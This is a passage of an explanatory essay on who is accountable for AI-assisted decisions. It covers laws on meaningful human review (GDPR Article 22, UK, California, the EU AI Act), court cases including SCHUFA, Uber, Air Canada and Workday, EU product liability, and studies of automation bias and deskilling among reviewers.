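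Some theorists would have systems make no recommendation in such cases, but Kozlovski points out that this could make the systems nearly useless if the cases are common. Another possibility comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks that when reasons don't settle a choice, a person can commit to one option and so make it the right one for her. This suits choosing a career better than allocating an organ for transplant, where the patients will want to know that the doctor followed a fair rule. But in hiring, for example, a system could present several good candidates and leave the choice to the manager, who could then fairly be asked to defend it.

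This problem affects explanations more than blame. Kozlovski accepts that knowing a decision did not rest on plainly bad reasons may be enough to settle whether someone deserves blame. Herbert could notice that a system was marking people down for their ethnicity without having a perfect ranking of the candidates.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

The most influential legal test of human involvement is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan application. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects the rule with human dignity, since it protects people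 from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision.

Article 22 is worded as a right, but it works as a general prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Each exception also requires safeguards, which under the contract and consent exceptions include the person's right to have a human intervene, to give their view and to contest the decision.

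Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but the EU's data protection regulators have warned that companies cannot avoid it by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies a system's results without actually influencing them, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight must be more than a "token gesture" and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who should consider all the relevant data. The regulators also expect a company to record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

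The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gives lenders a score predicting whether a person will repay. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA for information about her score and for the deletion of some of her data. SCHUFA maintained that the lenders made the actual decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

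The CJEU ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to the woman, because it would not have counted as making a decision, and the bank could not have explained the score, because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The ruling treats the decision as made at the step that determined the outcome, rather than the step where somebody signed, much as the contribution view would. It also avoids a difficult inquiry into what the bank's staff were thinking, because the pattern of refusals shows how much the score mattered. The court did not say how strong the pattern must be, so it is unclear whether the ruling would apply if a low score led to refusal in, say, 70 per cent of cases. A strong pattern can also arise without staff deferring to the score, since careful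 loan officers would usually agree with an accurate one.

### Uber's fraud reviewers

In April 2023, a few months before the SCHUFA ruling, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked directly at what human reviewers did. It decided three linked cases brought by drivers who wanted to know how the systems of the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had reached decisions about them. One case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated on suspicion of fraud, according to a report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

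Uber replied that people had made the final decisions. It said that whenever its software signalled possible fraud, a specialist risk team in Kraków investigated by hand. The lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act" (Turner, 2023). It therefore treated the decisions as solely automated.

Uber lost this point for lack of evidence. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the court also had no examples or figures showing what happened to drivers after a first warning and a temporary block. The simplest way to show that the team's members had some influence would have been to give figures on how often they had cleared a driver. A low number would not have proved that they were careless, because the software might have been accurate, but Uber's case was weak without a single example.

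Zhou lost the crystal-cat case in Beijing for a similar reason, but Zhou wanted credit for being involved, whereas Uber wanted to avoid the duties that come with automated decisions. In Amsterdam, the missing evidence counted against Uber, which could have kept records. Any workable rule on accountability would have to treat missing evidence the same way.

The court found that several other practices also counted as automated decisions, including allocating rides, calculating prices and assigning drivers "fraud probability scores". The drivers were entitled to information about the logic behind these decisions. According to Eurofound (2023), an EU agency that studies working conditions, the companies could not cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain them.

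### The British and Californian definitions

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, according to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*. The new articles took effect in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human ..." in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

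The Act does not define "meaningful" further, but ministers can make regulations that say which kinds of involvement count. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, had given more detailed advice under the old law. It said reviewers must take an active part, weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, and consider all the available data along with other relevant factors. They must also have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

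Britain has changed the consequences of failing the test more than the test itself. British companies no longer need one of the three EU exceptions to automate a significant decision, unless it relies on especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. They must instead tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. In the EU, a company that fails the test may have broken the law just by making the decision.

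California's privacy agency has written the most precise definition. Its rules on automated decision-making cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For a human to count as involved, she must do or have three things:

- She must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
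- She must review and analyse the output, together with any other information that is relevant to making or changing the decision.
- She must have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The rules apply to significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. If there is no human involvement in this sense, businesses must generally tell people about the technology beforehand, explain on request how it was used and, with some exceptions, allow them to opt out. Businesses that already use the technology for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

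These criteria would help examine many of the arrangements already described. If UnitedHealth's staff had to stick closely to nH Predict's estimates, as patients allege, its reviewers might have met the first two criteria but hardly the third. The official with sixty benefit cases to approve in a morning would probably fail the second.

An earlier draft of the Californian rules was closer to the SCHUFA ruling because it also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. Under the final version, a loan officer who properly analyses each score counts as involved even if she nearly always follows it. The CJEU's approach is better at catching officers who only pretend to analyse the score, but it is less fair than California's to those who really do.

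Like California's law on insurers' refusals, this test sets no minimum time for a review. It also doesn't require the reviewer to understand how the system reached its output. If Herbert had known how to read the hiring system's rankings, compared them with the candidates' applications and had full authority to choose April, he would have been meaningfully involved under California's rules, even though he could not see the bias.

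### Designing systems that people can oversee

These privacy laws mainly apply once a company has taken the human out of the decision or reduced their role to a formality. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also covers AI-assisted decisions. It requires developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

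What this requires depends on the risk and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor how it is working
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for certain police and border uses. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

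Article 14 comes close to turning tracing into a design rule, because it requires that someone be able to understand the system and act on that understanding. But like the FDA's independent-review test, it governs how a system is designed, not how people use it. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest safeguard, and it takes experiments to show whether it improves people's decisions.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Until then, Article 22 remains the main EU rule on whether a human was meaningfully involved in such decisions.

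### Why a token review does not settle who is to blame

Most of these laws determine what a company owes the person affected, not whether the reviewer did anything wrong. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that the court found Uber had infringed the right to information under Article 15 of the GDPR for three of the four drivers whose accounts it had deactivated. The court did not have to decide whether any member of the team in Kraków deserved blame.

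A review can be a token gesture whether or not the reviewer is at fault. She may have had no power to disagree, in which case it would be unfair to blame her for the result. Or she may have had the power, the training and plenty of time, but approved everything because she could not be bothered to read it. In both cases the review would be symbolic and the decisions automated, but only the second reviewer was negligent.

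A finding that human involvement was meaningful doesn't clear the reviewer of blame. If she reads a driver's whole file, considers it carefully and deactivates his account because she dislikes his accent, her involvement was still meaningful. The driver would lose the special protections against automated decisions and would have to rely on other law, such as the rules against discrimination. The privacy laws protect people from having no human decide their case, so he would also lose those protections if she had made an honest mistake.

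The threshold in one of these laws therefore cannot simply be used to assign blame. The separate criteria are more useful than the overall result. Under the control view, an investigator mostly needs to know whether the reviewer could interpret the output, had time to analyse it and was free to reject it. If the reviewer had all three and did not use them, she bears considerable responsibility. If she lacked any of them, the investigator should find out who gave her the job without the means to do it.

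## The case for holding developers and deployers accountable

A reviewer who has no time or authority to reject a system's output is doing a job that her employer designed, often around software that another company built. On the fourth view of accountability, the company that built the system (the developer) and the one that put it to use (the deployer) should answer for the decision. People who hold this view think it is a mistake to begin by looking for an individual who contributed enough, signed the result or had real control.

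Part of the argument is economic. If a program wrongly clears one scan in a thousand and hospitals use it on two million scans a year, it makes 2,000 errors a year. Thousands of radiologists could each try to catch a few of them, or the developer could correct the model once. The hospitals could also buy a better program or give their radiologists more time. Some errors will remain, but firms can insure against them and spread the cost over everyone who uses the software, whereas the same loss could ruin a single patient.

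### Blame that falls on the nearest person

The rest of the argument is about fairness. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator for the failure of a system the operator only partly controlled. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of the article's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had to infer the water level from a tank that stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but other people had designed the misleading control room, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged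 pipe.

Elish finds a more formal version of this in aviation. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over in an emergency. People are bad at taking over suddenly, especially when automation has left them out of practice. But if the pilot fails to take over in time, the autopilot has still worked as certified, so by that standard only the pilot can be at fault.

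In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's factory-fitted automatic braking was off. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

This does not make the driver blameless, since she was reportedly streaming a television programme. Elish also offers the concept as a description of how people perceive blame, not as a theory of legal liability. Operators do not always absorb the blame. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press and the lawsuits focused on the manufacturer. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and investigators had traced it before the public heard about it.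 An official who approves benefit decisions is more exposed to blame, because she has the file in front of her and her name is on it.

### Rules that add a human

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that the law can create this position. The article surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Many of them let an agency use an algorithm for serious decisions as long as a human oversees it. Green thinks the research shows that people cannot oversee algorithms reliably. If so, the rules make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers pass accountability to junior staff.

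Green would replace these rules with "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision and provide evidence that any human review improves the results. The agency could go ahead only after public review and approval. A benefits office would have to show that an official with sixty files to approve in a morning can catch the software's mistakes. If she could not, her supervisors would find out before anyone lost a payment. The proposal fits public bodies better than private firms, which have no obvious public to ask for approval.

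Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, are less sceptical about human reviewers but think lawmakers often add them carelessly. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a human to make up for something that algorithms do badly. The human and the machine may then fail in ways that neither would alone, as when a pilot has seconds to take over from an autopilot.

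Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of people and machines, starting with what the human is there to do. That person might correct errors, stop the system in an emergency, give reasons, treat people with dignity or slow the process down. Each role has different requirements. Someone who corrects errors needs time and information, and someone who is there to treat claimants with dignity has to meet them, but someone whose role is to take the blame needs none of these things.

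### Liability for employees and for chatbots

The law has long held firms accountable for harm caused by their staff. If an employee negligently harms someone in the course of her work, her employer must generally compensate the victim, even if it hired, trained and supervised her well. The rationale is that the employer profits from the work, organises it and can insure against the harm.

This rule has a gap where AI is involved, because it applies only when an employee has done something wrong. If a hospital doctor reasonably follows a program's bad recommendation, she was not negligent, so the hospital is not liable for her actions under the rule. The rule doesn't cover the program's error either, because software is not an employee. The patient must show that the hospital itself was careless, perhaps in how it chose or tested the program.

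In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for what its chatbot told a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the date on their ticket, but the airline did not accept applications after travel, as another page of its website explained. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", when it was just part of the website. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

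In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong answer without having to identify an employee who had written or approved it. The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. This was not strict liability, so a company with good evidence of testing might have had a defence. The case was also easy because the customer got the answer directly from the chatbot, with no professional involved. If an agent had read out the chatbot's answer over the phone, the airline could have blamed the agent internally, but it would still have owed Moffatt the money.

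### Treating a supplier as the employer's agent

Suing the deployer is less useful if only the supplier knew what was wrong with the system. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used screening tools from Workday, a supplier of personnel software, and was rejected each time. He alleges that the tools discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. Workday replied that it only sold software and that employment discrimination laws did not cover it.

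Those laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case proceed because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday the traditional hiring task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Mobley had applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, which suggested that no human had made the decision. But See and Tyman (2024) point out that the software may only have been applying an employer's minimum requirements.

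At the hearing, the court asked Workday about a hypothetical supplier whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who use the tool without knowing this are not discriminating intentionally, so unless the supplier counts as their agent, nobody appears to be liable for intentional discrimination. This is a legal version of the responsibility gap, and the court closed it by allowing applicants to sue the firm that knew about the screening. The ruling does not release the employers from liability. The ruling would also help someone like April, the candidate whom a hiring manager rejected on the advice of a system whose bias he could not see.

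The court drew a limit. If an employer used a spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) explains that the court used the same distinction in May 2025, when it allowed a nationwide group of older applicants to join the age claim. The group includes people whom Workday's AI scored or ranked, but not people who failed criteria that an employer had chosen. A court that wants to hold firms accountable therefore still has to ask who contributed what, but about companies rather than their staff.

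No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let most of the newer claims proceed, including one that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse a wider class action. The company says it "made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also says the named applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, it weakens the claim that the AI caused the rejections, although rejection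 and silence are common enough that the comparison could miss a real effect. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

### Europe's new rules on defective software

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must compensate people whom a defective product injures, however careful it was. But American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that contractual limits on liability and the distance between AI companies and the people harmed make it harder for victims to recover compensation. The article proposes moving liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it.

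The EU has moved in that direction with its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software and AI systems. It exempts free and open-source software that isn't supplied commercially. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after sale. A developer also remains liable for defects caused by its own later updates. These rules would greatly weaken the excuse of Matthias's programmer, who blamed what the machine had learned since delivery.

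A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
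- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court will presume it.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose a program recommends ten times the right dose of a blood thinner and a patient has a serious bleed. She may never be able to prove which part of the model failed, but she could show that the dose was plainly wrong and that overdoses cause bleeding. The developer would then have to show that something else caused the bleed.

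The directive is much less useful for most of the decisions people worry about. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but a purely financial loss or discrimination is not enough for a claim. Someone who loses their benefits or is refused a loan cannot use it. It also does not usually apply to deployers unless they substantially modified the system.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have filled part of this gap by making fault easier to prove in claims against developers and deployers, including discrimination claims. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so that October. Claimants must therefore rely on each country's ordinary rules about fault, along with data protection and discrimination law.

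### No defence that the AI acted alone

California has taken a narrower approach. Since 1 January 2026, under AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Connecticut has a similar rule for employers. Since October 2026, they cannot answer a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of automated hiring technology, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

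AB 316 stops a developer from blaming the machine for harm, but it does not create liability. The claimant must still prove her case, and the defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was at fault. For example, a developer can argue that a doctor should have noticed the problem. Elish warns about this argument, though it will sometimes be correct.

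### Would professionals take less care?

Doctors and officials can still face consequences when firms have to pay for errors. In England, public hospitals pay for the negligence of the doctors they employ, and a regulator can strike those doctors off. An employer can also discipline someone who had the means to catch an error and did not try. It is reasonable to worry that doctors and officials would check less carefully if only firms faced consequences, but few people propose such a system.

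Under the European directive, the victim's compensation does not depend on how the defendants split the cost. A manufacturer cannot reduce the patient's compensation by showing that her doctor was also careless, but it can try to recover part of the money from the doctor or the hospital afterwards, if national law allows.

Suppose a patient loses €100,000, and a court finds the developer 70 per cent responsible and the hospital, under ordinary negligence law, 30 per cent. If they are jointly liable, she can collect the full amount from either. If the hospital pays, it can claim €70,000 back from the developer. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the hospital loses that money. This is harsh, but the hospital, unlike the patient, chose the developer. Joint liability also stops each of them from delaying payment by blaming the other.

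### Uses that the developer could not foresee

A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot cannot know that a benefits office will use it to judge whether claimants are honest. Holding the company liable for every such use would be odd and might keep useful systems off the market. Insurers may also struggle to price a kind of error that has never happened before.

The best reply is to divide liability according to what each firm decided. The developer would be liable for how the system performs in the uses it advertises or should expect, and the deployer for choosing a different use or changing the settings. The distinction between Workday's AI and an employer's own criteria follows this division. But some harms come from a combination of the two firms' choices that neither could have predicted. Unless a member state decides otherwise, the European directive exempts a manufacturer from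 liability if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. If the law also requires the deployer to be at fault, the victim gets nothing. A legislature could make the deployer pay in these cases without finding it at fault, since it chose to expose people to the risk and profited from doing so.

### Money without an explanation

Moffatt won the case but never learned why the chatbot was wrong. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. A firm may be willing to pay a claim to avoid explaining itself.

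Liability can even make explanations harder to obtain, because a company that expects to be sued has good reason to run its tests through lawyers. In May 2026 the court in the Workday case ruled that Workday could keep its bias tests of one tool confidential, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Strydom reports that the applicants also failed to get other candidates' records from Workday, because the records belong to the employers and Workday's contracts bar it from freely accessing them.

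Supporters of the fourth view can reply that the law may impose a duty to explain as well as a duty to pay. American lenders already have to give reasons for refusing credit, and British banks have to name a senior manager for each part of the business. Green's proposal would also require an agency to publish its reasons for using the system. These duties fall on organisations, so they fit the fourth view. A claimant can learn from the published reasons why the office bought the software, and from a senior manager how it was tested. But the office still needs to employ someone who can read her file and explain why the software stopped her payments.

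## Does reviewing an AI's output give a person control over it?

Rules that hold people accountable for what they sign assume that a reviewer can catch an AI system's mistakes. Green's case against human oversight draws on research suggesting that people can't do this reliably. The dispute is mostly factual, and researchers have tested whether people catch mistakes by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and recording how they respond.

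A reviewer controls the outcome only if her decision depends on whether the output is right. If she accepts everything, she adds nothing. She also adds nothing if she rejects outputs more or less at random, even though she often disagrees with the machine. A good experiment on review therefore includes both correct and incorrect outputs.

### Wrong advice for doctors and caseworkers

The best-known early result comes from a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the least experienced radiologists got 79.7 per cent of ratings right when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3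 and 45.5 per cent.

Language models pose the same problem, even for doctors trained in AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The doctors with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for the others, and put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent.

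The second group resisted the planted errors better than these averages suggest. If its doctors had copied every error, they could have got at most half their diagnoses right. Assuming they did as well as the first group on the three sound cases, they put the right diagnosis first in about 62 per cent of the flawed ones. So they had some control, but not enough for a patient to rely on. The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether faulty advice was worse than no advice.

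*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on benefits work. The researchers asked 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits, who help people apply for food stamps, 45 multiple-choice questions each about the rules. Caseworkers without help got 49 per cent right. The rest saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers fixed how often the suggestions were correct. Even the worst chatbots, which were right 53 to 73 per cent of the time, raised the average to 57 per cent. The best raised it to 76 per cent.

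On the easiest questions, which most caseworkers could answer by themselves, a wrong suggestion from the chatbot cut accuracy by two-thirds. On the hardest, they got only 65 per cent right even when the chatbot was always correct. The caseworkers didn't simply approve every suggestion, but they weren't a reliable check on the chatbot either, since they accepted wrong suggestions on questions they probably could have answered and rejected correct ones when they needed help.

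### Ignoring an AI and still absorbing its bias

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between the applicants in each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

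Some professionals chose alone, while others had recommendations from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a separate grade for each characteristic, so they could see when a woman lost marks because of her gender.

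The professionals followed the two systems at the same low rate. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. But the generic system still changed whom they chose. Professionals working alone tended to favour women, while those using the generic system favoured men and discriminated against Italians. These results explain why the EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's in-house policy team, reported that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, while its 2025 summary stressed that they were as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one.

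Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias, but it is still a problem for anyone who relies on human review. The professionals were free to refuse, could see the relevant information and had been warned about one specific fault. Those conditions would satisfy much of what the legal tests of meaningful involvement require, yet the professionals did not filter out that fault. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override.

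### Reviewers with real cases

Reviewers have done better in some real workplaces, particularly where they have information that the system lacks. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in an American child protection service, where teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 predicting from past records how likely a child was to end up in foster care. Children in this group later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the others, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

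The teams did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from searching through a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. They also had the new allegation, whereas the score came from older records. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they could not test this directly because legal and practical obstacles prevented them from letting the algorithm decide. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the score helped the workers, but weaker evidence that they corrected it.

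Loan officers at a Chinese small-business lender had plenty of power to overrule an AI but gained little by using it. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied loans that the officers approved in 2024, usually after a half-hour online meeting with the borrower. The AI had advised refusing 61 per cent of these loans. It proposed an amount and an interest rate even for loans it would refuse, so the researchers could compare the officers' profits with what the AI's terms would have earned. The officers improved on the AI in 52 per cent of cases, but on average they reduced profit by about 0.5 per cent of the amount lent.

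The officers did better when they used information that is hard to put in a database, such as whether a borrower's family would help with repayments. They did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. The data cover only approved loans, so they don't show whether the officers were right about the people they turned away.

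### What helps a reviewer catch mistakes

Reviewers need something to check the output against. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more to an AI when its claims are harder to verify. One remedy is for the system to cite its evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested this on debt cases that a court may decide without hearing from the debtor. Reviewers had to check, for example, whether the creditor had documented the balance and sued in time. An AI assistant that cited passages in the filings raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, cut their time by more than a quarter, and reduced errors about the balance by 62 per cent. The comparison group had no AI help, so the citations may not account for all of the improvement.

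Explanations of how an AI reached its answer help less consistently. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference to performance on average. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the same experiments by whether participants were told the right answer after each case. With explanations and this feedback, people using AI did 0.30 standard deviations better than the better of the human or the AI alone. With explanations but no feedback, they did 0.31 standard deviations worse.

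It makes sense that explanations would help people who get feedback, because an explanation is useful only to someone who has learned which explanations go with mistakes. But the gain with feedback is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero, and none of the experiments randomly assigned who got feedback. Most officials get little feedback. A caseworker who wrongly stops someone's payments may hear about it months later if the claimant appeals, and otherwise never will.

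Loan evaluators in a field experiment benefited from seeing an algorithm's reasons. According to an interview with the researcher Tian Lu in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), they did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they chose their disagreements better, mainly by noticing when its reasons contradicted one another. They wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving many more bad ones. Evaluators who disagreed too often made worse decisions. Lu and Zhang found in *1 + 1 > 2?* that, at an Asian microloan company, explanations worked best when evaluators also had a lot of information about the applicant, which gave them something to compare with the algorithm's answer.

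The largest effect came from changing how a chatbot presented itself. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), Indian community health workers accepted more than half of a chatbot's wrong answers to fairly clear-cut questions. They trusted 90 per cent of the wrong answers when the chatbot was called "Friend-Bot", but only 9.1 per cent when it was called "Health-Dept-Bot". They still trusted 90.5 per cent of Health-Dept-Bot's correct answers. An effect this large needs repeating elsewhere before an employer relies on it.

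Asking reviewers to decide before they see the output leaves a record of what they would have done alone. In a laboratory study described in *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, people changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Sticking to a first answer protects a reviewer from bad advice but also stops her from using good advice. Whether it improves her decisions depends on how accurate she is compared with the system.

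Some reviewers probably need more time, but time alone is not enough. The doctors in Pakistan had over 12 minutes for each case and still missed planted errors. At the Chinese lender, officers did worse at peak hours and just before dinner, but the effect was at most 5.5 per cent of a standard deviation. Neither study gave some reviewers extra time and compared them with the rest, and neither involved a workload close to sixty files in a morning.

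The evidence on training is also incomplete. Every doctor in the Pakistani trial had taken the course, so the result shows only that 20 hours of training did not eliminate the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong and ensuring that overriding the system does not hurt their careers. It does not estimate how much either would help. An employer could also plant such cases in a reviewer's ordinary work. This would give her the feedback that the experiments suggest she needs and let her employer measure how many errors she misses. A benefits office would have to withdraw the planted cases before anyone lost money.

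### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who can catch errors today may be less able to do so after a few months with the system. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2025 study of Polish specialists who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Their hospitals introduced software that flags adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the software arrived, the specialists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without it.

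The fall was six percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher. The study used past records from four centres and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or not, according to The Hospitalist. Another change during the same period could therefore explain part of the fall. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, says more studies are needed to confirm the result.

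It is also unclear whether the specialists lost their skill or just paid less attention. The researchers suggest that regular use of AI can make doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. The difference matters for blame because a doctor who could have found the growth but stopped concentrating still had control and failed to use it. If she had lost the ability, she did not have control at that moment, and the hospital that arranged her work may be more at fault than she is.

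People who learn their job with AI may never learn to review its work. The AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic programming task and prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Scientific American. The assisted engineers did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, which they would need to do when reviewing an AI's work.

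The legal tests of human involvement consider whether the reviewer is competent, and an employer can easily cite a qualification she earned before the software arrived. The Polish study suggests that this qualification may stop reflecting her ability within months. A better test would repeatedly measure how well she does without the system. Regular practice without AI might preserve her skill, but if the software finds more adenomas than she does, more will be missed in the patients she examines for practice.

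### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer

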